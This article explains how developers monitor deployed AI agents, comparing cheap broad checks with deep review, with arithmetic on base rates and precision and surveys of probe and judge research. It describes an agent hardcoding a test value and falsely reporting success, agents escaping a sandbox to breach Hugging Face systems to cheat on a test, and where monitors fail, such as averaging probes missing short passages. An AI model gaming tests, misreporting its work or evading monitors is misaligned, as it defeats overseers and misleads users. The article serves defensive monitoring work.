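# Coverage versus depth in monitoring deployed AI agents

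## What does it mean to monitor an AI agent, and why must one choose?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which let it search the web, edit files, run code and exchange messages with other agents, often over many steps that no person approves individually. Monitoring an agent means examining the evidence it leaves for signs of trouble. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody sanctioned. Developers need this evidence because training does not ensure that agents behave well. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers cannot yet guarantee agents will behave as intended, and includes an incident in AISI's own testing among recent failures.

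Agents produce far more work than anyone can read carefully. A developer can run a quick automatic check on all of it, read a small share closely, or use the automatic check to choose what to read closely.

### What there is to read

The unit of monitoring here is the run, the full record of an agent's work on one task. A coding run starts with a user's request. The model then writes reasoning, issues a tool call (a structured request such as "open this file" or "run this command"), receives the result, and repeats these steps until it finishes or gives up. Runs can be long. The 96 runs that *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (Ferrao and Kumar, 2026) used to time its monitors averaged 12,430 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is many pages of text, much of it code and program output.

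An agent's actions and their results are the easiest evidence to collect, because any system that carries out the agent's tool calls can record them. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces before acting, and it may state a purpose that isn't clear from the action alone. The model's activations are the numbers its network computes while processing each token. Outside logs come from other systems and include network traffic, login records and the history of a shared server. Taylor and colleagues report that developers now commonly have a language model read the actions, the reasoning or both, alongside conventional security and network monitoring.

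More evidence should improve a monitor's verdicts, but some kinds may become unavailable or unreliable. Ferrao and Kumar deliberately limit their monitors to messages, actions and tool results. They argue that a future model might reason internally without leaving any text, and that training can change activations so that they no longer reveal bad behaviour. Activations can also be read only by someone with access to the model's internals.

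### From rule checks to human readers

The simplest monitor is a rule check, which compares each action with a fixed list of patterns, such as commands that delete data or addresses outside the company network, and flags any match. A small classifier replaces the list with a statistical model trained on labelled examples, and it outputs a score. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the activations of the agent's model, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it runs. Since the model computes these anyway, a probe needs almost no extra compute.

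A model judge is a language model instructed to read a run and grade it. Some judges write a rationale before giving a score, while others give only the score. The monitors that Ferrao and Kumar trained read the instruction and the run, and the score is the probability that the model assigns to "harmful" over "benign" as its next token. On the same hardware, the underlying models took about ten times as long when they wrote a rationale.

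An investigating agent can look beyond the run it is reviewing by opening the files that the first agent changed, querying logs and checking related runs before it reaches a conclusion. A person can do all of this more slowly, and can also ask a colleague whether somebody approved an action that looks odd.

Costs roughly rise from rule checks to human review, though the categories overlap. A small model judge that answers in one step can be cheap enough to use on every run, while a strong one that reasons at length may not be.

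### Coverage and depth

Coverage is the share of all agent activity that some monitor reads. A developer who keeps an inventory of its agents can calculate it. Depth is how much evidence and effort go into judging one run. It has no natural unit because it depends on how capable the monitor is, how long it may reason, and whether it can look anything up.

A developer can have broad coverage with little depth, or the reverse. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), which proposes that independent evaluators test developers' safety claims from the inside, therefore treats the two separately. The evaluators would test the claim that monitors run in every internal setting where agents work, and also the claim that those monitors would detect an agent operating out of its developer's control. Evidence that monitors run in all these settings is not evidence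 that they would detect such an agent.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a sales tax function because one of the project's automated tests keeps failing. The rule check on this run looks for destructive commands, protected files and unfamiliar network addresses.

| Step in the run | Result of the rule check | What a careful reader notices |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the tax function and the failing test | No match | An ordinary start |
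| It changes the formula and runs the tests; one still fails | No match | A real attempt at the repair |
| It adds a line that returns 8.25 whenever the order total is exactly 100 | No match: the agent may edit this file | 100 is the total that the test uses, so the line satisfies the test and leaves the function broken |
| It runs the tests again and all of them pass | No match | The pass is worthless after the previous step |
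| It tells the user that the tax calculation now works | No match | The statement is false |

Honest agents routinely issue each of these commands, so a longer list of forbidden commands would not help. The fault is in how the steps relate to each other, and a reader has to consider the test, the edit and the closing message together to find it.

The rule check is better at catching other bad runs. If an agent erases a customer database with a single command, a pattern match finds it immediately and at almost no cost, while a careful reader who opens one run in a hundred will probably never see it.

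### Before the action or after it

A blocking monitor must approve an action before it happens. Coding agents already work under such monitors. Ferrao and Kumar describe two examples, the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the auto-review of OpenAI's Codex. In both, a separate model replaces the person who would otherwise click "approve". When that model refuses an action, the agent has to find another way, and after repeated refusals it stops and asks the user. Mistaken refusals therefore interrupt legitimate work, and the agent has to wait for a decision even when the monitor correctly approves the action.

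Reviewing an agent's actions after the fact does not delay the agent and allows time for thorough analysis, but it cannot prevent the actions under review. It can prevent more of the harm that would follow when the lag is shorter. A monitor that reads a run minutes behind the agent may stop the rest of a long intrusion, but one that reads it a week later can only help repair the damage.

Timing also limits depth. In the tax example, a blocking monitor examines the suspicious edit before the agent has written its false report to the user, whereas someone who reads the finished run can see both. The earlier, less informed verdict is still more useful when an action is irreversible, so a developer has reason to use blocking monitors for a few dangerous kinds of action and later review for the rest.

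### Four rates

Monitors err both by missing bad runs (those containing the behaviour the monitor is meant to find) and by flagging harmless ones. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 runs, 20 of them bad.

| | Bad runs | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all runs that are bad, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad, 16 of 65, or about 25%.

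It is easy to confuse the last two. This monitor wrongly flags only one harmless run in twenty, and yet three out of four of its flags are false alarms, simply because harmless runs are so much more common. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

If the base rate falls to one bad run in 1,000 and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, then among 10,000 runs it flags 8 of the 10 bad ones and about 500 harmless ones. Precision drops to 1.6%, so reviewers open about 60 flagged runs for every bad one they find.

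Many monitors return a score, and the developer sets the threshold at which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more bad runs but also flags more harmless ones, so a detection rate means little without its false positive rate. Ferrao and Kumar write that where people can audit only a small share of actions, a monitor is useful only if it ranks agents with a harmful secret objective above almost all honest ones.

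### Three ways to spend a fixed budget

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar of the Partnership on AI and Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations (2026) imagine a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. The bank would find it impractical to store and process every reasoning step and tool call, and automatic detection would also take computing power. When a monitor flagged a possible violation, someone who knows the field would still have to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory.

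One response is to check everything lightly. No run goes unread, but runs like the tax repair go through with a clean result.

Another way to monitor agents is to read a sample of their runs closely. Network security has long used samples; Srikumar and Nguyen mention logging one packet in every thousand. If the runs are selected at random, as in a random audit, reviewers have a fair chance of understanding whatever is in the sample, including kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to write a rule for. But a developer whose review budget (the number of runs it can review thoroughly in a given period) covers 1% of runs leaves 99% unread, including, on average, 99% of the bad ones.

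The remaining option is to let the light check choose which runs get a close reading. Passing a run up this way is called escalation, and a series of such stages is called a cascade. Anthropic has built its classifiers for policy violations this way, with a lightweight check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis of the small share that is flagged. Research on AI control, which studies how to use an agent safely even if it is trying to cause harm, includes a similar method called "trusted monitoring". A weaker model that developers trust rates how suspicious each of the agent's actions is, and people audit the ones it rates highest. This directs thorough review to the most suspicious cases, but a bad run that the light check scores as harmless never reaches the close reader, who would have understood it.

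Srikumar and Nguyen advise varying the effort with the stakes, so that an agent that checks loan applications is monitored more heavily than one that summarises meetings. This is sensible and applies to all three options, but it relies on someone knowing beforehand where the danger is. They also address the objection that developers should confine agents, for instance in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), instead of monitoring them. They reply that confinement guards against the failures a designer has predicted, so monitoring is needed for the rest.

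### July 2026: an evaluation without its monitor

The article came out on 16 July 2026, the same day that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion relevant to both points.

OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of several models in a sandbox, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full capability. The agents escaped the sandbox and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents were largely trying to cheat on their test by finding the solutions elsewhere. OpenAI discovered the activity through a security alert on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

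OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning. They covered many of its training runs and a "significant majority" of internal coding use, but none of these evaluations. The technical report released with OpenAI's blog post explains that the company had historically focused this monitoring on coding rather than research workloads. A monitor on these evaluations would have had evidence to read, since one agent had written of its own conduct, "This is arguably unauthorized."

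According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it had in place by August would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitor's detection of the behaviours involved during the investigation, with the benefit of hindsight. It is not known how well the July monitor would have done if someone had switched it on.

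Missing coverage was only part of the problem. An internal team had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that on 27 June a security tool raised an alert, responders traced it to agents in an evaluation, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. The alert was correct and people investigated it, but they underestimated how serious it was.

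OpenAI has since begun to require monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so a false positive now halts an experiment if nobody can explain it in time. By October, the company had arranged its monitors in layers, from activation probes at the bottom to human responders at the top, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

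## How many bad runs does each approach catch?

Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs a day and one in 10,000 is bad, which makes 100 bad runs a day. Reviewers can check 500 runs a day. For simplicity, assume they recognise every bad run they open, so the number they catch depends only on which 500 they choose.

The developer also has a cheap monitor that reads all the traffic. It has an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, so each day it flags 80 bad runs and 9,999 harmless ones. Its precision is 80 in 10,079, or about 0.8%.

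Each day, the cheap monitor alone produces enough flags to occupy the reviewers for 20 days. The developer could instead pause every flagged run automatically, which would stop 80 bad runs but interrupt about 125 harmless runs for each bad one. Either way, the monitor would miss the other 20 bad runs. A clean result is only mildly reassuring, since about one in 49,500 unflagged runs is bad, compared with one in 10,000 of all runs.

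Reviewers who pick 500 runs a day at random from all traffic find an average of 0.05 bad runs a day, or one every 20 days. If they pick 500 at random from the flags instead, they find about 4 a day. This is about 80 times as many, a factor equal to the detection rate divided by the share of all runs that the monitor flags (0.8 / 0.0101). When bad runs are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so the factor is close to the detection rate divided by the false positive rate (d / f). Halving the false positive rate would therefore nearly double the daily catch, to about 8, while a perfect detection rate would raise it only to about 5.

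### Taking the highest scores first

Reviewers still catch only four of the 100 bad runs, and they don't open another 76 that the monitor flagged. Most monitors return a score, though, so reviewers can open the highest-scoring runs first. How much this helps depends on how the bad runs score compared with the other flagged runs.

Imagine two monitors, A and B, that flag the same 80 bad runs and 9,999 harmless ones. Monitor A puts 40 of the bad runs among the day's 500 highest scores. Monitor B puts only one there, because it gives higher scores to harmless runs that look alarming, such as authorised tests of the company's own defences.

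| Which 500 runs the reviewers open | Bad runs found per day, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Any runs, at random | 0.05 |
| Flagged runs, at random | 4 |
| Monitor A's highest scores | 40 |
| Monitor B's highest scores | 1 |

Reviewers using monitor B would do better to check its flags in random order than to follow its ranking. But the two monitors have the same detection rate, false positive rate and precision at the usual threshold, so a developer could not tell them apart from those numbers.

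A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's detection rate (vertical) against its false positive rate (horizontal) at every threshold. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so strict that the monitor flags nothing. As the threshold falls, the curve climbs towards the top right, where the monitor flags everything. The area under the whole curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

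Reviewers read 500 of the million runs, or 0.05%, so the number of bad runs they catch depends on the part of the curve with false positive rates up to about 0.05%. That part contributes at most 0.0005 to the total area. If the curves of A and B coincide at false positive rates of 1% and above, their areas differ by less than 0.01. A monitor that scored 500 harmless runs above every bad run and made no other mistake would have an AUROC of 0.9995, but its reviewers would find no bad runs.

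A monitor with a high AUROC can catch most bad runs or none of them when its threshold is set to allow few false alarms. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested several probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent reads. One probe ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction at least once in ten attempts. On two other tasks, monitors that combined activations with visible text had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93 and caught 64% and 72% of the positive cases at their 5% thresholds.

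One remedy is to measure only the left part of the curve. Ferrao and Kumar report pAUROC@20, the area under the curve for false positive rates up to 20%, rescaled so that a perfect monitor scores 1. Partial area can favor a different monitor than full AUROC does. When Gao tuned a monitor for false positive rates up to 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it caught 81% of positive cases, up from 78%, with fewer false alarms. The gain depended on the range chosen, since a version tuned for 5% did worse than the original.

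For the developer with 500 reviews, even pAUROC@20 is far too broad, because the range of false positive rates that matters is one four-hundredth as wide. The most useful number is the detection rate at the false positive rate that 500 reviews allow. Coarse scores can make it impossible to set a threshold at that rate. If a model judge grades runs from 0 to 10 and 3,000 of them get a 10, reviewers can only pick 500 of those at random. Ferrao and Kumar's monitors avoid such ties by giving continuous scores.

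Measuring a very low false positive rate also takes a lot of harmless data. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 independent harmless runs without a false alarm, because a monitor with a rate of 0.05% would have a 5% chance of passing that test (0.9995⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Gao uses the same calculation to set thresholds and needs at least 59 independent harmless cases for a 5% limit on false alarms and 29 for a 10% limit. One of the experiments had 23, so no threshold qualified. Thresholds set with enough data can still exceed their limit on new cases. Two that Gao set for 10% false alarms on AgentDojo produced 19% and 20%.

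### What random audits can find

The same calculation gives the power of a random audit. If b is the base rate, each randomly chosen run is harmless with probability 1 − b, and n of them are all harmless with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad run in n reviews is therefore

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ.

In the example, a day's 500 reviews have a 4.9% chance of finding at least one bad run. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 reviews, or 60 days of work. In general, the number of reviews needed for a 95% chance is about three divided by the base rate of bad runs.

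| Base rate | Random reviews for a 95% chance of at least one bad run | Time at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 60 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | About 20 months |

The formula doesn't include the total number of runs, so a developer with ten million runs a day needs the same 30,000 reviews to find a problem that affects one run in 10,000. The share of traffic that must be audited for this purpose therefore falls as traffic grows. After 30,000 clean reviews, the developer can be 95% confident that the problem affects fewer than one run in 10,000, provided that reviewers recognise the bad runs they open. If they overlook half of those runs, they need twice as many reviews.

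Finding one instance of a problem is much easier than finding every instance. The agents produce 6,000 bad runs over the 60 days, and the reviewers can expect to open three of them.

A related formula applies to one particular behaviour that agents repeat k times. If reviewers open a random share s of all runs, they see at least one instance with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

Here s is 0.05%. If the behaviour occurs 1,000 times, the reviewers have a 39% chance of seeing it at least once. The chance reaches 95% at about 6,000 occurrences. On average, the first instance they see is the 2,000th.

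That may be good enough for a frequent fault that does modest damage each time. If 1% of coding runs contain a repair that only makes the test pass, like the tax repair in the earlier example, the developer will almost certainly find several in the first day's audit. The developer can then look for the cause, and perhaps write a check for the pattern that takes little compute.

Random audits are very unlikely to catch a single disastrous act. If an agent erases a customer database once, that run has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being sampled, and raising the chance to 95% would require reviewers to read 95% of all runs. Even if a monitor reads every run and flags this one, reviewers who pick at random from its 10,079 flags have only a 5% chance of reviewing it. Protecting against such acts requires a monitor that either blocks them or reliably ranks them at the very top of the review list.

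Random audits are more likely to catch a kind of misbehaviour the more often it occurs, because they select each run regardless of its contents. The same may not be true of a cheap monitor. An 80% detection rate could mean that the monitor has an 80% chance of catching each bad run, or that it always catches four of five equally common kinds of misbehaviour and never catches the fifth. In the second case, reviewers who open only flagged runs would never see the fifth kind, however often it occurred. Random audits would eventually find it, which is a reason to keep some of them even though each one is much less likely to find misbehaviour than a review of a flagged run.

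### Errors over many actions

So far, each run has received one verdict. A monitor that judges every action separately has many opportunities to raise a false alarm within a single run. If it wrongly flags a proportion p of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless runs with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where n is now the number of actions in a run. A false positive rate of 0.1% sounds excellent. Over 200 actions, it flags about 18% of harmless runs, which in the example means some 181,000 a day. To hold the figure at 1% of runs, the monitor could afford only one error in about 20,000 actions.

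Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. An agent that repeats one odd but legitimate command fifty times may trigger fifty false alarms in the same run and none elsewhere. According to Gao, the share of harmless runs flagged lies between p and n × p for any pattern of errors, which here means between 0.1% and 20%. A per-action rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many runs will need attention. Detection doesn't necessarily rise as much as false alarms do, because a bad run may contain only one or two actions that give it away.

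Anthropic has published figures that allow a rough check. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by employees. If errors were independent, 55% of harmless sessions with 200 checked actions would contain a mistaken block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that at one customer, the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions contained a block of any kind, justified or not. At a 0.4% error rate, independent errors alone would produce that share in sessions with only 26 checked actions. Gusto's sessions may involve few checked actions, since the classifier does not check file reads and edits within a project. The errors may also cluster, or the error rate at Gusto may be lower than in the test. The published figures are not enough to tell which of these explanations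 is right.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. In auto mode, a mistaken refusal usually leads to a single retry. The system returns control to a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and at a 0.4% error rate an honest agent would need about 5,000 checked actions to collect twenty mistaken refusals. If a single flagged action instead sent the whole run to a reviewer, the same errors would produce more reviews than the budget allows. A developer who reviews whole runs should set the threshold by the highest score within each harmless run, so that the false positive rate is the share of harmless runs sent to reviewers. Gao does this with groups of attempts at the same task.

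### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

This problem arose in computer security well before AI agents existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied a result from medical testing to software that monitors computers for intruders. If a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is to assume that the chance is 99%.

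Axelsson then imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur daily, each leaving traces in ten records, so two records in every 100,000 are evidence of an intrusion. Even a system that catches all of these records must keep its false positive rate to about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it catches only 70% of them at that rate, 58% of its alarms are still genuine. But when Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten, a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 gave about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only around 2% of alarms would be genuine. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such a system more than missed intrusions do. In the published tests that Axelsson compared, several detectors had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, though the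 best came close to the requirement.

The same arithmetic applies to agents, but many evaluations obscure its effect because they test on unrealistically large shares of bad runs. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but its precision was 7.6% when 2% of runs contained attacks, and would be 0.4% if 0.1% did. For this reason, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, avoid the common F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate. They report the detection rate at a fixed limit on false positives, which does not depend on how many attacks the benchmark contains.

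Precision also depends on how closely the harmless runs resemble attacks. Abbasi and colleagues included "hard negatives", harmless runs that are hard to tell from attacks. Their detector flagged 39% of these and 12% of ordinary harmless runs. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A developer whose agents do security work can expect more false alarms than one whose agents book travel, even with the same monitor.

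Axelsson assumed his base rate, and it fits some kinds of agent misbehaviour better than others. Hijacked agents may be as rare as intruders, but ordinary failures are probably much more common. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector of failed runs with a 63% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate. If 5% of runs failed, a quarter of its flags would be correct, which many teams could manage. If 1% failed, only 6% of its flags would be correct. The paper advises developers to choose the threshold by the number of alerts they can handle.

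Axelsson expected the precision of intrusion detection to fall as computers got faster, because they would produce more log data without attracting proportionately more intruders. When AI agents themselves cause the trouble, bad runs can grow in proportion to traffic. Precision then stays the same, but a fixed review budget covers a shrinking share of the bad runs.

The largest difference is who reads the alarms. Axelsson assumed a single security officer with other duties, who would soon learn to ignore a system that was wrong half the time. A precision of 0.8% would be far too low for that officer, but it can be quite workable if another model reads the flags, because the model won't start ignoring them after many false alarms and the developer can run many copies. The middle layers of OpenAI's system work this way, using a model-based reviewer, an investigating agent and an automated investigation.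 Such stages can raise the precision of the flags that reach people, though they also add costs and errors.

Axelsson's worry still applies to the alarms that do reach a person. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff to draw on and relied on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills. A study that Anthropic commissioned provides more direct evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's commands, and the organisers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

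## How accurate are cheap monitors on the work of agents?

The cheap monitor in the earlier example caught 80% of bad runs at a 1% false positive rate, figures chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Some real cheap monitors do better than that on benchmarks, others do little better than chance, and the same monitor can do both on different sets of runs.

### Rules and word counts

A rule check can be accurate when the bad behaviour takes a predictable form. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used rules to study false success, in which an agent tells the user that a task is done when it isn't. Advani examined 1,730 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies, in which the final state of the database showed that the agent had failed. One list of patterns matched claims of completion in the agent's closing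 message, such as "successfully", and another matched admissions such as "I cannot". A run counted as a false success if only the first list matched. These labels agreed with human labels in 91.5% of 200 runs, compared with 83.5% for GPT-5 given the same definitions.

The rules did well because the database had already shown whether the task had succeeded. Without the database, the rules would be useless, since an agent that really has issued a refund also reports success.

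Simple rules can also be enough to catch crude reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The tax repair in the earlier example is a case of this. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* trained a very small model on arithmetic problems, using an answer-checking program with a deliberate flaw. The model learned only obvious tricks, and matching strings in its output caught them as well as a probe did.

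Advani's main detector is a small classifier. It counts the words and two-word phrases in a run, gives more weight to those that are rare across all runs, and uses a set of decision trees to turn the results into a score. Advani trained it to separate 616 false successes from 8,146 real ones and compared it with model judges. When each monitor flagged the 5% of runs it scored as most suspicious, the detector found 51% of the false successes and the best judge found 6%.

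The two figures come from different mixes of runs, but correcting for this changes little. The published precision figures imply that about 7% of the detector's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect monitor that flagged 5% of runs in the judge's mix could find only about 11% of the false successes. On the detector's mix, the judge's threshold would flag about 4% of runs and find 6% of the false successes, hardly better than choosing runs at random. The detector also has the higher AUROC, a measure that does not depend on the mix. It scored 0.83 on tasks absent from its training, while no combination of five judge models and six ways of presenting the run exceeded 0.64.

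The judges seem to have taken confident language as evidence. On a 0-to-1 scale for completion, three of them rated runs containing claims of completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs containing admissions of failure, regardless of the real outcome. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. The detector had used the outcomes of thousands of similar runs to learn which wordings tended to accompany a false claim.

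Advani defined false success by the words of the closing message and then trained a detector on those words, but the detector worked nearly as well without them. Hiding the 30 most telling trigger words lowered its AUROC by only 0.001, and a version that never saw the closing message scored 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one that saw only that message. Advani also repeated the experiment on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, where agents record success or failure in a database. The labels there did not depend on language, and the detector saw only the sequence of calls to the apps. It reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.54 for the best judge.

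This is strong evidence that a trained detector can beat an untrained judge at recognising one well-defined fault. It is weaker evidence about judges in general, because the five models dated from 2024 and 2025, had no labelled examples to learn from, and could not query the database to check whether a refund existed.

### Averages, maxima and long inputs

At each layer of a language model, a token's activation is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Call the activation of the j-th token xⱼ. A linear probe has a list of weights w of the same length, and w·xⱼ means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. For an input of n tokens, the simplest probe takes the average:

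score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ).

A standard function then converts the score into a probability. To choose w, researchers run the language model on labelled examples, save its activations, and adjust w, without changing the model, until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

A probe that averages its token scores can miss a short harmful passage in a long input. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens that each score 10, and every other token scores −1. In an input of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5, which is clearly suspicious. In an input of 100,000 tokens, it is −0.99, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the passage. The maximum is 10 in both cases, so a probe that uses the maximum would still find the passage.

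But a single odd token can easily distort a maximum, and longer inputs contain more such tokens, just as a run with more actions gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. One compromise is to average the scores within each ten-token window and take the highest average. If one stray token scores 10 and the other nine in its window score −1, that window averages 0.1, while a window inside the harmful passage still averages 10.

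Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested these options at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers used short prompts to train most of the probes and to set the thresholds. They then tested the probes on long prompts, including some with harmful requests placed before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

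| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 14% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight each token gets in the average | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0% |
| Probe that adds up the maxima of 20 sets of weights | 10% | 0% | 21% | 82% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% |
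| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 9% | 6% | 14% | 0.7% |

The probe with windows came close to the model judge with a tiny fraction of the computation, and combining the two did slightly better than either alone. The probe was still clearly worse than the judge on multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and turn harmful over several messages. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much computation.

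Kramár and colleagues measured how well probes screen users' requests but did not test them on agents' actions. Actions can be harder to judge because a run may be bad even if no single message in it is harmful. The problem with length should also apply to agents, since a 50-token dishonest edit makes up 0.4% of the text in the 12,430-token runs described earlier.

### Probes for what agents do

Gao argues that a model's activations in principle add no information to the text, because the model computes them from that text. A monitor given all the same text could do at least as well as a probe if it were good enough at interpreting it. A probe can therefore have two advantages. It may extract information with less compute, and it may draw on text that other monitors are not given, such as private reasoning.

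*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) shows how large the first advantage can be. The study compared pairs of runs with identical messages and an identical final action. The runs differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called. One version of the description lacked some information, which made the call unsafe. Three guard models, which are small language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe, ranked these pairs no better than chance. Yet the guards' activations contained useful information about the action that their verdicts did not reflect, since a simple linear readout of those activations put up to 94% of the pairs in the right order. When the researchers made the same change to a tool that the agent never called, the readout fell to about chance, so it was responding to the tool's role in the action and not to the edit itself.

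The researchers also looked for openly harmful content, which the guards' own verdicts did detect. The weights for detecting harmful content had almost no directional similarity to those for detecting unsafe tool use, and each set did worse on the other's pairs. A probe trained on harmful requests may therefore miss an agent that pays an invoice that the user only asked it to review.

The interpretability company Goodfire has built probes for reward hacking. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes how researchers found a direction in the activations using simple, synthetic code examples. They took the difference between the average activations on two contrasting groups of examples. To check what the direction represented, they looked for the passages of internet text that scored highest on it. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests,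 and another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information for itself. Neither resembles the training examples, which suggests that the direction represents something like gaming a measure rather than a quirk of the code.

Goodfire reports that its probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch hacks missed by model judges that read the agent's reasoning. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* supports the basic finding. Its linear classifiers, applied to features of the activations in several model families, could distinguish reward hacking from honest work while the model was still writing.

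A probe can reach high precision more easily on reward hacking in Goodfire's setting than on rare misconduct, because the reward hacking is so common. Goodfire tested three open models on three benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. These figures include conduct as mild as copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem independently. The monitor in the earlier example, which had a precision of 1.6% when one run in 1,000 was bad, would have a precision of 94% if half the runs were bad.

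### A small encoder for whole runs

A company that rents its agents from another developer may be unable to use probes on them. It could instead train a small separate model, an encoder, that compresses the text of a run into a short list of numbers.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained an encoder with 14 million parameters on a laptop in 15 hours. It reads up to 4,096 tokens of a run, including the task, the agent's written reasoning, its commands and their output, and returns 128 numbers that represent a point on a sphere. Each training run had three yes-or-no labels, for whether the agent earned its reward, whether it did so by hacking, and whether the experimenters had told it to hack. For every pair of runs, training penalised the encoder by

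(distance between the two points − 2 × number of differing labels / 3)².

Runs with the same labels therefore ended up close together and far from runs with different labels. A linear probe on the 128 numbers then estimated the probability that a run was a hack.

The runs came from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of command-line tasks that agents can cheat on. On 690 test runs from tasks not used in training, the encoder and its probe caught 83% of hacks at a 5% false positive rate. On an easier set of 442 runs, which excluded agents that were told to hack but earned no reward by hacking, the encoder caught 91% and a GPT-5.4 judge caught 71%. The two had nearly the same AUROC (0.965 for the encoder and 0.951 for the judge), so the encoder's advantage was mostly at low false positive rates.

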